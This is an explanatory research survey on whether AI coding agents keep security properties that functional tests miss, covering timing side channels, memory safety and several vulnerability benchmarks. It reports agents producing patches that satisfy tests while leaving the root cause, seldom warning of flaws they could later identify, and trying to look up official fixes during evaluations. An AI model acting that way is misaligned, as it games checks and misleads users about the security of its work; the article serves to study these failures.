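# Can coding agents preserve security properties that tests never check?

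## Why can a change pass every test and still lose a security property?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a code base, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. A programmer describes a task in plain language, such as fixing a bug or speeding up encryption, and the agent changes the program, often in more places than anyone will read line by line. The agent and the programmer usually check the result with functional tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones.

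Security depends partly on how a program runs, which this comparison leaves out. A decryption routine can return the right message every time and still run slightly longer for some keys than for others, which may let an attacker who measures the time precisely work out the key. A routine that unpacks network messages can handle every message in the test suite and still write outside its own memory on a message the tests don't include. Timing and memory use are non-functional properties, meaning requirements on how a program runs rather than on what it outputs. A change can violate either kind of requirement while every test still passes.

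### Passing the tests as the finish line

Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to Claude Code, advises users to give the agent a check it can run itself. The agent then keeps revising its work and rerunning the check until it passes. Without a check, it stops when the work looks done. OpenAI's *Best practices* similarly advises Codex users to state in the request what must be true before the task is complete, and gives passing tests as its first example. Neither guide limits the check to functional tests, so a tool that looks for timing leaks could serve as the check. But an agent works with the checks a project already has, and even cryptographic libraries mostly lack one for timing. Jančár's *The need for constant-time cryptography* reports that, around 2022, eleven of fifteen popular libraries automatically tested their code for correctness, but only four tested it for timing leaks.

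Tests also shape the model before any user meets it. OpenAI trained codex-1, the model that powered the Codex agent at its launch in 2025, by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* lists running tests until they pass among the results of that training. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, write out the standard reward for such agents. Let oₜ(s) be 1 if the changed program s passes hidden test t, and 0 if it fails. With m tests the reward is the product

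R(s) = o₁(s) × o₂(s) × … × oₘ(s),

which equals 1 when every test passes and 0 otherwise. A few of the tests fail before the change and check that the agent delivered what the request asked for. The others, usually the majority, pass already and guard existing behaviour. Two changes that pass the same tests earn the same reward, however differently they run. Xu and colleagues improve on this reward by giving harder tests more weight, but test results remain its only input, so a change with a timing leak and the same change without it still score alike.

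A change that passes every test can also be unacceptable for reasons other than security. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing changes that agents from 2024 and 2025 wrote for a common benchmark. This is evidence that passing tests guarantees little, but it doesn't measure what agents can do at their best, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

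### Two ways to compare a secret tag

Suppose a server accepts a message only if the message carries the right 16-byte tag, which nobody can compute without a secret key. For each incoming message the server computes the correct tag and compares it with the one the sender supplied. An attacker without the key has to guess. Two routines for the comparison, in the language C, might look like this:

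```c
int equal_early(const uint8_t *tag, const uint8_t *guess) {
    for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++)
        if (tag[i] != guess[i]) return 0;
    return 1;
}

int equal_fixed(const uint8_t *tag, const uint8_t *guess) {
    uint8_t diff = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++)
        diff |= tag[i] ^ guess[i];
    return diff == 0;
}
```

`equal_early` returns "no" at the first byte that differs, while `equal_fixed` always goes through all 16 bytes. In `equal_fixed`, `^` gives zero for two equal bytes and a nonzero value for unequal ones, and `|=` collects the results in `diff`, so `diff` ends at zero only if every byte matched.

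| First differing byte | Answer from both routines | Steps in `equal_early` | Steps in `equal_fixed` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | no | 1 | 16 |
| 9th | no | 9 | 16 |
| 16th | no | 16 | 16 |
| none | yes | 16 | 16 |

Both routines return the same result for all 2²⁵⁶ combinations of tag and guess, so even a test suite that tried every combination would not show a difference between them.

The running time of `equal_early`, however, depends on how many leading bytes of the guess are correct. An attacker who can measure it can find the tag one byte at a time, trying at most 256 values for each of 16 bytes, or 4,096 guesses in all. Without the leak, the attacker would have to search 2¹²⁸ possible tags, which is infeasible. Real measurements are noisy, so how many times the attacker must repeat each guess depends on the noise and the size of the leak, and sometimes there is too much noise for the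 attack to work.

The C library's memory comparison function, `memcmp`, also stops at the first difference, because it has to be fast. Jančár notes that researchers used this behaviour to attack several implementations of post-quantum cryptography (schemes meant to withstand quantum computers). Replacing the loop in `equal_fixed` with a call to `memcmp` would make the code shorter and faster, and a reviewer could easily mistake the change for a simple cleanup.

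Measuring running time in the test suite would not necessarily help. A random guess differs from the tag in the first byte 255 times out of 256, so `equal_early` takes about 1.004 steps on average over random guesses, and the measurements would look almost constant.

### Kocher's timing attacks

The tag comparison leaks through a side channel, a route by which information about a secret escapes through timing, memory access patterns or power use rather than output. The study of timing as a side channel dates to 1996, when cryptographer Paul Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed how much a small leak can reveal.

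Kocher's main target was the calculation yˣ mod n, the core of Diffie-Hellman key exchange and RSA, where x is the private key. A simple program works through the bits of x in order and performs an extra multiplication only when a bit is 1. The time each multiplication takes also varies slightly with the numbers involved. The attacker knows many values of y and the total time for each. For each guess at the next key bits, the attacker can calculate how long the early steps should have taken and subtract that from the total times. The remaining times vary less than the totals if the guess is right and more if it is wrong.

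In Kocher's experiment on a 120-MHz PC, one such calculation took about 420 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.235 milliseconds, or about 0.06%. With 250 measurements, comparing the remaining variation picked out the right candidate over a wrong one in 88.5% of trials. An attacker can notice a mistake and go back, because it makes all later guesses look meaningless. Kocher's method could recover the whole key, rather than just something coarse like how many of its bits are 1, from a program whose every answer was correct.

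Kocher also explained why the obvious remedies fall short. Random delays give limited protection, because the number of measurements an attacker needs grows only with the square of the noise. Making every operation take the same time is hard, because compiler optimizations, memory caches and the processor's instructions all introduce timing variation that isn't visible in the source code.

### Constant time as a comparison of two runs

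The usual defence is constant-time code, in which branches, memory addresses and variable-time instructions do not depend on secrets. Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues (2025) note in *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* that the name is a misnomer. A constant-time program may still take longer on a long message than on a short one, provided that the length is public.

A precise definition has to fix what the attacker can observe, and such a list of assumed observations is a leakage model. In the usual model, every branch reveals which way it went and every memory access reveals its address. Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025), in *Decompiling for Constant-Time Analysis*, justify this by the processor's caches, small fast stores of recently used instructions and data, from which an attacker can infer both. Write L(p, s) for the sequence of observations when a program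 runs on public input p and secret s. The program is constant-time if

L(p, s₁) = L(p, s₂) for every public input p and every two secrets s₁ and s₂.

*Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) gives an equivalent wording for deterministic programs: the observations depend only on the public input.

In the tag comparison, p is the guess and s is the correct tag. Suppose the guess is 16 zero bytes, s₁ is a tag whose first byte is 1, and s₂ is fifteen zeros followed by a 1. Both routines return "no" for both tags. For s₁, `equal_early` produces a single branch observation, "leave". For s₂, it produces "continue" fifteen times and then "leave". The sequences differ, so the routine is not constant-time. `equal_fixed` loops sixteen times and touches the same addresses in both cases, which satisfies the equation for the source code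 as written, although a compiler may undo this. The server must eventually accept or reject the message, and that last branch depends on the tag. Analysts handle this by declassifying the answer, which means treating it as information the attacker may have.

The definition protects only against leaks that the leakage model includes. Adjonyo and colleagues list leaks outside the usual model of branches and addresses. On the Cortex-M3, a common ARM processor, the time a multiplication instruction takes depends on the numbers it multiplies. Division has the same problem on many processors, and the KyberSlash attack exploited it in widely used post-quantum code. Some secret values also heat a chip more than others, and the processor slows down in response. Deciding which of these leaks to include in the model requires judgement about the hardware and the level of security the software needs.

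In the example, neither run of `equal_early` is wrong by itself. Either number of steps, one or sixteen, would be fine if every run took that many. The fault is that the two runs differ, so no rule about single runs can capture it. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general theory of requirements of this kind. It models a run as a trace, which is a sequence of states, and a system as the set of all its traces. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if each of its traces, taken alone, is in the set. One example from the paper is the rule that a system may not write to the network after it has read from a file. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted *sets* of traces, so whether one trace is acceptable can depend on which other traces the same system can produce.

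Every information-flow policy that Clarkson and Schneider examined is a hyperproperty and not a trace property. Constant time closely resembles one of them, observational determinism. It requires that if two runs look the same at the start to an observer who cannot see secrets, they continue to look the same. Two finite traces are enough to show that a system violates this policy. Clarkson and Schneider also prove that a requirement that k traces can refute is equivalent to a single-trace requirement on k copies of the system running side by side. For constant time, k is 2, so methods for reasoning about single runs can be applied to two copies of the program running side by side.

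An ordinary functional test records the output but not L(p, s), and it checks one run at a time. A test harness could record branches and addresses and compare pairs of runs, but it would test only the pairs somebody chose, while the definition covers all pairs.

### Memory safety and the inputs nobody tried

Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. A single run with one bad access is enough to show a violation, without a second run for comparison. But the property must hold for every input, and a test suite tries only a few, so a change can pass every test and still allow a bad access on an untested input.

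A C routine might copy a name from a message into a 64-byte buffer, taking the name's length from a two-byte field in the message without checking it. The field can hold 65,536 values, but only 0 to 64 are safe. Tests with ordinary names pass. At length 65, the routine writes one byte past the end of the buffer, but a test may still pass because C doesn't check for this. The extra byte may land in unused space between variables, or in a variable that the program never reads again, leaving the output correct. A longer name may let the sender overwrite data that determines what the program does next. Programmers look for such errors with sanitizers, which add checks that stop a program at an invalid memory access, and with fuzzing, which runs the program on many generated inputs. These errors are at least as serious a concern as timing, since by Jančár's account the serious vulnerabilities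 in cryptographic libraries and smartcards have come mostly from memory errors and mistakes in logic.

Security rules can fail in the same way in languages that check memory accesses automatically. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write network software in Python through the same coding agent. In one setting, the agent received five to eight functional tests per task and up to three rounds of repair, and the researchers then attacked the finished program. One task was to reassemble a data packet that arrives in fragments. A safe program discards the packet if fragments overlap, because different machines may piece the overlap together differently.

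Three programs written by Kimi-2.6 passed the whole test suite but did not check for overlap, although the instructions listed that rule. Among attacks with a clear outcome, 8 of 9, 8 of 9 and 6 of 7 succeeded against the three programs. When the same model received the full security specification, 0, 2 and 0 of 9 attacks succeeded. Kimi-2.6 was the extreme case, and the median model's programs resisted every reassembly attack in the same setting. However, the test results did not distinguish the vulnerable programs from the resistant ones.

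### Invisible and unsampled properties

The missing overlap check violates an unsampled property, meaning that the violation would show in the output, but only on inputs nobody tried, in this case overlapping fragments. The timing of the tag comparison is an invisible property because no input makes it show in the output. The stray byte that causes no crash has both problems at first. A sanitizer that stops the program at the bad write makes the violation visible, but someone still has to find an input that triggers it.

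Better tests leave less of a program's behavior unsampled. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) pairs each functional test with a security test that uses hostile input to probe for a known type of weakness. The choice of inputs also matters in cryptography. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes a cryptographic library that coding agents wrote in SPARK, a language built for machine-checked proofs. One routine, part of the post-quantum scheme FrodoKEM, always packed two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The routine passed the official test values for the smallest version, and only the values for the larger versions exposed the error.

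The limit of this approach is a machine-checked proof that the output is right on every possible input. Even that proof would not establish an invisible property. One could soundly prove that `equal_early` always gives the right answer, and the routine would still leak the tag.

Giving an agent tests may even make its code less secure. Li and colleagues report that attacks on web-forwarding programs written by one model, MiniMax-2.5, succeeded 25% of the time when the agent had no tests and 42% when it had them. They suggest that repairs aimed at passing tests can introduce new weaknesses in the code they change. This explanation is plausible, but with four attacks on each of three programs, the difference is about two attacks out of twelve, which could easily be chance.

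Functional proofs don't check timing. Philipp reasoned that an agent can't be expected to establish a property it gets no feedback on, and so turned two timing checkers into a pass-or-fail gate inside the agent's loop, alongside the tests and the prover.

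## How often do agents' working changes turn out to be insecure?

To measure how often agents write insecure code, researchers take a feature that a human programmer once implemented with a security flaw and have an agent implement it from scratch. The request describes what the feature should do but doesn't mention the flaw. The researchers then run functional tests, along with security tests that the agent has never seen. On three benchmarks of this kind, between about half and four fifths of the best agents' working changes were insecure. The tasks come from cases that people had got wrong, so the rate for ordinary changes is probably lower.

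### Returning to the original mistake

*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on coding tasks in which a programmer originally introduced a vulnerability. The researchers started with 4,993 known vulnerabilities in open-source C and C++ projects, each with a proof of vulnerability, a program that confirms whether the flaw is present. To find the commit (a recorded change to the code) that introduced each flaw, they used an algorithm to pick candidates from the project's history, then ran the proof on the code just before and just after each candidate. They kept a vulnerability only if the proof failed before the commit and worked after it. Further filtering left 105 tasks from 41 projects, all involving memory safety. The agent receives the project as it stood before the commit, on average about 555,000 lines of code, and a roughly 200-word description of what to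 add.

Each result falls into one of four classes:

- **Incorrect:** on at least one of the project's own tests, the agent's version behaves differently from the human programmer's version.
- **Correct but vulnerable:** the tests agree, but the proof of vulnerability still works.
- **Correct but suspicious:** the tests agree and the proof fails, but Semgrep, a scanner that searches source code for risky patterns, raises a new warning.
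- **Correct and secure:** the tests agree, the proof fails and the scanner finds nothing new.

The best result came from SWE-agent, an open-source agent program, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its changes were correct in 46.7% of tasks and both correct and secure in 23.8%, so about half of its working changes failed a security check. Across all fifteen combinations of agent and model, changes were both correct and secure in an average of 11.6% of tasks.

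Being classed as suspicious is weak evidence that a solution has a flaw. When Chen and colleagues examined 120 flagged programs by hand, they judged 11.4% vulnerable, 39.0% risky under certain conditions and 49.6% harmless. But only 4.9% of all solutions were classed as suspicious, so even if every warning were false, the average share of correct and secure solutions would rise only to about 16.5%. The "correct and secure" class may also include insecure solutions, because the proof checks for one historical flaw and the scanner can miss a new one.

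### Newer models and other kinds of flaw

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from 100 Python projects. It covers 79 categories of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. For each task, the researchers found a commit that fixed a vulnerability, removed the affected feature from the last version before the fix, and had an agent write it again. The tests that programmers had added with the fix served as hidden security tests. A task qualified only if the vulnerable version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the fixed version passed both. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57.0% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%.

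In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (October 2026) reported results for newer models on 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. They turned each vulnerability into three tasks: filling in missing functions, writing whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. They replaced many existing security tests because some only searched the source text, so an agent could pass them by writing the right words in a comment. The new tests attack the running program. As a control, they pasted the text of each fix into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that the tests still failed.

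| Benchmark | Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureVibeBench | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 23.8% | 49% (includes suspicious) |
| SusVibes | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SusVibes | SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |
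| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Claude Code, Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% |

The best scores of 23.8% and 25.1% come from benchmarks with different tasks, so their similarity doesn't show that models made no progress on security. Comparing models within one benchmark is more informative. On the Last Secure Code Benchmark, functional pass rates ranged from 73.6% to 91.3%. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass rate but the lowest rate of secure working code, so the models' ranking on functional tests was a poor guide to their ranking on security.

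Success on one version of a task also doesn't reliably predict success on the others. Claude Fable 5, which had the best record, handled all three versions securely for only 12% of the vulnerabilities. Together, the six models solved 198 of the 450 tasks securely, compared with 113 for Claude Fable 5 alone. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that having a second model review the first one's work would catch more flaws, but they did not test this.

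The benchmark comes partly from the team behind the Qwen models, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write its tests and task descriptions. That model ranked third of the six, so its involvement did not obviously improve its result.

### Flaws that agents avoid and flaws they miss

Agents did best on flaws that ordinary careful coding prevents. Wu and colleagues found that, averaged over the six models, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced code that was both working and secure. The figure was 23.9% for injection, in which hostile input runs as a command or query, 18.3% for access control, and 0.7% for information exposure, in which a program reveals data it should withhold.

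Two tasks illustrate the difference. In libheif, an image library, a function had to follow a list of references that could be empty in a malformed image. Five of the six models handled the empty list safely, which takes about one line of code. GPT-5.6 Sol left out the check, as the original programmers had, and its version crashed on the malformed images. In LocalAI, a program for running AI models, a function had to read files from addresses that users supply. The real fix restricts the function to one directory, which none of the six models did. GPT-5.6 Sol's version passed all 12 functional tests and failed all 11 security tests.

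The LocalAI request didn't include a rule about which files a user may read, so the benchmark arguably penalises agents for not guessing one. It is right to count such failures if the aim is to find out how secure the code is when users leave security to the agent. But the failures don't show that an agent would break a rule it had been given.

More testing by the agent doesn't necessarily improve security, because agents tend to test ordinary use. Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks for a service that imports configuration files, which helped it find and fix a mistake in how the service handled damaged archives. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it trusted instructions embedded in uploaded files. None of Kimi-K3's checks had included a malicious file.

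### Security reminders and agent programs

A general reminder to write secure code can help a good deal. Wu and colleagues reran four of the models with one added sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol produced working, secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 gained 15.6 and 16.9 percentage points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1. Functional pass rates changed by about three points at most. Even with the reminder, more than half of the tasks ended without working, secure code.

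The results from SusVibes are less encouraging, since its main runs already included a reminder to follow good security practice. Zhao and colleagues then tried stronger guidance with Claude 4 Sonnet. When the agent first had to choose the likely weaknesses from a list, secure working code rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but working code of any kind fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. When they told the agent which kind of weakness to avoid, 15.1% of its code was secure and working, and 55.4% worked whether or not it was secure. The newer models in Wu and colleagues' experiment may make better use of such advice, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

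Results also depend on the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions and runs the loop of editing and testing. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used 307 tasks that consist of a description with no existing code. On average across Python, C++ and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 wrote code that passed every functional and security test for 15.6% of tasks in the Codex scaffold, but only 6.4% in OpenHands. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 2.9% in Claude Code, less than half its score without a scaffold.

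Although the workspace was empty, OpenHands spent more than half of its actions on steps suited to an existing project, such as listing directories and searching for instruction files. The agents also wrote their own tests and stopped once those passed. Patir and colleagues do not extend these findings to existing code bases, where scaffolds have more to work with. SusVibes gives some reason for that caution, because the share of secure solutions varied much less on tasks that every scaffold completed, from 17.4% for Claude Code to 23.3% for SWE-agent.

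Patir and colleagues read a sample of failed programs and found that they usually had some defence. Nine of the ten failures to control hostile input involved a check, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden values, that didn't cover the attack. A reviewer who only confirms that a check exists could approve all nine.

### Flaws copied from nearby code

Agents read the surrounding code to learn how a project does things, and they can copy its mistakes. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 pairs of tasks in five real C and C++ projects. In both tasks of a pair, the agent has to write the same missing code in the same place. The tasks differ in whether similar code elsewhere in the project includes the necessary safety check. For one pair, GPT-5.6 Sol read the neighbouring file both times and included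 a bounds check only when that file had one.

Across all pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91.0% of the time with secure code nearby and 42.0% of the time with insecure code nearby. Success meant that the project compiled and a known exploit (an input that triggers the flaw) no longer crashed it. The average drop across five models was 35.4 percentage points, and the smallest drop was 25.0. The five included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the newest models in any of the studies discussed here. The researchers ran no functional tests in this experiment, so some of the successful code may not have worked as intended.

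In a further experiment, which used 96 small web services, the agent wrote a new service in a project that contained unrelated ones. Insecure services in the project lowered the rate of code that both worked and was secure by an average of 3.4 points compared with having no other services, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. These effects are much smaller, probably because the agent didn't need the other services to do its task.

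In the C and C++ tasks, telling agents to follow the project's existing style widened the gap between results with secure and insecure code nearby for every model, to as much as 55 points. A general security reminder narrowed the gap but did not close it. Given the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time when the nearby code was secure, but only 68.0% of the time when it was insecure.

The agents could often identify the flaw when asked afterwards. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable implementations by three of the models and asked whether the code contained any bugs. The models named the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases, though their original closing messages had almost never warned of it. Claude Opus 5.5 had warned most often, in 11.8% of cases. Asking for a review is therefore an easy improvement, but how many false alarms it would raise is unknown, because the researchers didn't ask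 the same question about secure implementations.

The models cited similar vulnerable code in 76.5% of cases when asked to explain their choices, but explanations given afterward may not describe what led to those choices. The paired tasks are better evidence because the tasks in each pair differed only in the nearby code.

### Repairing known vulnerabilities

Programmers also use agents to fix flaws, and here the request is explicitly about security. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a large test by the company, which makes a password manager. Its researchers chose six recent vulnerabilities whose fixes involve several files, functions or paths through the code, in software such as Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each produced 540 patches per vulnerability, or 6,480 in all.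 The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to look up the official fix, and sorted the other 6,080:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability fixed, other behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
| Vulnerability fixed, other behaviour wrongly changed | 20.1% |
| Vulnerability still present, new vulnerability added, or both | 53.9% |

The 20.1% includes patches that reject valid input along with hostile input, or subtly change how a program interprets expressions. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%.

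Patches were better when the prompt accurately described the cause and the fix. Even then, only 31% were complete fixes without side effects, compared with 15% when the prompt was deliberately wrong. A wrong diagnosis in the request can therefore roughly halve the chance of a good repair.

Many of the patches closed only some of the vulnerable paths through the code, according to the researchers quoted in CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*. Others added checks that satisfied the tests but left the root cause in place. Even among patches that 1Password counted as complete fixes, with or without changed behaviour, more than a third were fragile in this way. In the library Spring AI, for example, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions and can run arbitrary code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the input, whereas the sound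 repair replaces the component with a restricted version so that no input can reach the dangerous operation.

A patch can block the exploit that prompted it and still leave the program open to another. *P2Patch* (2026) measured how often this happens by continuing to attack programs after a repair had passed its checks. In 41% of runs, the system produced a patch that stopped the original exploit but not a later exploit of the same vulnerability. An agent that stops once the original exploit fails would have accepted all of those patches.

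The 1Password percentages may not carry over to other vulnerabilities. They come from thousands of attempts at only six difficult cases, and success varied greatly from one case to the next. 1Password also acknowledges criticism that its limits on tools and cost may have held the models back. CyberScoop notes that the test left out newer models that their makers describe as much stronger at security work.

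Models do better on simple repairs. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026), the strongest model repaired 90% of a set of vulnerabilities. Models were most reliable where one standard replacement exists, such as a stronger password hash. The scoring only checked whether a secure text pattern had replaced an insecure one, which is a much easier test to pass than an attack on the running program.

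### Real pull requests and language models as judges

Outside benchmarks there is usually no hidden exploit to run, so researchers have to look for signs of insecurity in the code itself. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) examined 4,022 agent-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from the AIDev collection. They used a language model to judge the changed files, along with manual analysis, and found at least one "security smell", a pattern associated with security problems, in 38.9% of the pull requests.

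The 38.9% figure covers smells, which are not necessarily vulnerabilities. Of all the smells, 82.3% concerned supply-chain integrity, meaning whether a project can trust the outside code and tools it relies on. Such weaknesses may be serious or may never cause harm. Almost all the smells that the researchers rated critical were passwords or keys written directly into the code. Of the genuine leaked secrets, people rather than agents had introduced 67.6%, and the projects' automated and human reviews had missed 81.1% before the change was merged.

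How reliable a language model is as a judge depends on what it has to decide. The judge in Patir and colleagues' benchmark has a narrow job, for which it receives the program, a specific attack, a record of what happened when the program ran, and the result that the attack must not achieve. In one of their examples, two programs return nothing when given a forbidden file path, but the record shows that one tried to open the file before failing, while the other refused at once. On 307 cases labelled by people, the judge reached an F1 score of 0.895, where 1 means perfect agreement. Stronger judge models did about equally well. Scores were lowest for code and SQL injection, at about 0.67 to 0.75, but each had only five or six cases.

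A judge that reads a change without running it has much less evidence. It can estimate how common a recognisable pattern is across thousands of pull requests if people measure its errors on a sample. But it cannot establish that an attacker could exploit a pattern it flags, or that a change it passes is safe. In its comments to 1Password, Anthropic also recommended checking patches by running them rather than by inspection, and having human experts do the final review.

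### Comparison with human programmers

None of these studies gave the same tasks to a new group of programmers, so they cannot show whether agents write less secure code than people do. SecureVibeBench takes every task from a commit in which a person introduced a vulnerability, so the original programmers score zero by design. An agent that scores above zero is not necessarily better than people, because another programmer given the same request would probably have avoided some of the flaws.

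In one partial comparison, Chen and colleagues found that Semgrep raised new warnings in 4.9% of the agents' solutions relative to the code before the change. The figure fell by nearly half, to 2.6%, when they compared the solutions with the human programmer's version, which excludes warnings that the human's code also raises.

Human repairs can also be flawed. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) found defects in several official patches for access control flaws, and models produced working patches for some of the same vulnerabilities. In one case, model-written patches also closed a related hole that the project's maintainers had missed for more than three years. Overall, though, the models had limited ability to repair these flaws.

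### Errors in the tests

Security tests can be too lenient. They try only a few attacks (an average of 3.5 tests per task in SusVibes and 6.8 in the Last Secure Code Benchmark), and passing them rules out only those attacks. P2Patch's later exploits suggest how much such tests can miss, although P2Patch tailored its attacks to each patch.

Tests can also be too strict if they accept only the original programmer's solution. Five experts reviewed the SusVibes tests and found that 6.5% depended on details of the official fix, while another 44.0% might reject some unusual but secure solutions. Zhao and colleagues had the experts revise these tests before running the benchmark's final version. In a smaller study, *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026), correcting five tests that rejected valid fixes raised the models' success rates by 3 to 7 points.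 Errors of that size would matter for ranking two similar models, but they are far too small to explain a 60-point gap between the rates of working code and secure working code.

Public vulnerabilities are also difficult to use as tests because models may have seen the code in training. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, warn that a model can score well by remembering published fixes. Memorization can also lower a score. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the flaw. Agents may also try to look up the answer. In Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the project's source code in half of its attempts, but every retrieval failed because the researchers had turned off network access.

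Abdelnabi and colleagues add that an agent may write secure code in one run and vulnerable code in the next, and that an average hides this variation. The Last Secure Code Benchmark gave each model one attempt per task, so it estimates how often a first attempt is secure, but not how reliably an agent would write secure code for a particular task.

### Timing in these benchmarks

Most of the flaws in these benchmarks violate unsampled properties, so the right input can reveal them. The benchmarks almost entirely omit constant-time behaviour. SecureVibeBench covers only memory safety, and none of the 24 weakness categories in the Last Secure Code Benchmark concerns timing. The tasks in Sun and colleagues' study and the six vulnerabilities that 1Password chose don't concern timing either. DualGauge covers 90 categories, but its judge receives only a program's output and a record of which statements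 ran, and doesn't measure time or compare runs on different secrets.

SusVibes is the exception. Its categories include CWE-208, which covers timing differences that an attacker can observe. Zhao and colleagues describe an example from Django, a framework for building websites, in which the task was to write the function that checks a password. Some accounts have no usable password, and for these the secure version still does the work of a check so that the response takes about as long as usual. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a version that returned immediately. It gave the right answer, but the faster response revealed that the username existed, which helps an attacker choose whom to target.

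This leak is much coarser than one in a cryptographic routine, because the agent's version skips an entire password check. The hidden tests may not measure it directly. Wu and colleagues found that a Django test from SusVibes checks whether the code calls a protective helper function. Such a test can detect a missing call, but not a helper whose own running time depends on a secret.

The benchmarks therefore give no failure rate for constant-time code. Agents might do worse there than on memory safety, because careful programmers routinely write bounds checks, but they ordinarily compare two values by stopping at the first difference. This is a guess based on the pattern in Wu and colleagues' results, and testing it requires tasks built around cryptographic code.

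## What is known about agents writing and reviewing cryptographic code?

Cryptographic code can misuse a sound algorithm, for instance by repeating a value that must be unique to each message, or it can use the algorithm correctly and still leak a secret through its timing. Nearly all the published figures on model-written cryptography concern misuse. The evidence on timing consists of a few small studies and some real flaws that AI tools helped to find.

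Cryptographic code can pass its tests while misusing a nonce. Common encryption routines take a key, a message and a nonce, which is a number that a program may use only once with each key. If a program encrypts two messages with the same key and nonce, an eavesdropper can learn how the messages differ and may be able to forge new ones. Decryption still returns both messages correctly, so a test that encrypts and then decrypts will pass. A better test could encrypt twice and compare the nonces. Encrypting and then decrypting also won't reveal missing authentication, which lets an attacker alter an encrypted message unnoticed, but a test that alters one would. Timing leaks are harder to catch because they don't affect the output.

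### Misuse in Python programs

*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 150 short Python tasks, such as encrypting a message and storing it, with three prompts for each task. The neutral prompt is a request for production-ready code. The insecure prompt adds plausible bad advice, such as turning off certificate checks for compatibility. The secure prompt spells out good practice and forbids known mistakes. Each model answered every prompt five times, producing 2,250 programs.

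GPT-4o then checked each program several times for 58 kinds of vulnerability, citing the lines at fault, and a majority vote decided the result. On 210 programs that people also checked, its accuracy was about 86%. The table gives the share of programs with at least one vulnerability.

| Model | Secure prompt | Neutral prompt | Insecure prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 51.3% | 53.7% | 62.9% |
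| GPT-5.1 | 64.0% | 68.8% | 77.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 72.8% | 71.3% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 73.3% | 76.1% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 73.7% | 73.6% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% | 85.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.2% | 90.2% | 88.9% |
| All seven | 71.7% | 74.2% | 76.9% |

Replacing bad advice in the prompt with good advice lowered the overall vulnerability rate by only about five points. Good advice often removed the flaw that the prompt warned against, but a program counts as vulnerable if it has any of the 58 flaws, and many programs had others, most often failures of authentication. A program that encrypts without authentication counts as vulnerable even if the neutral prompt never asked for authentication.

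The ranking of the models is hard to interpret. Qwen2.5 Coder, a small model, had the lowest overall rate at 56.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest at 89.1%. The difference may partly reflect how much code each model wrote, since a longer program has more places for a flaw. Manolov and colleagues also scored the programs without testing whether they worked.

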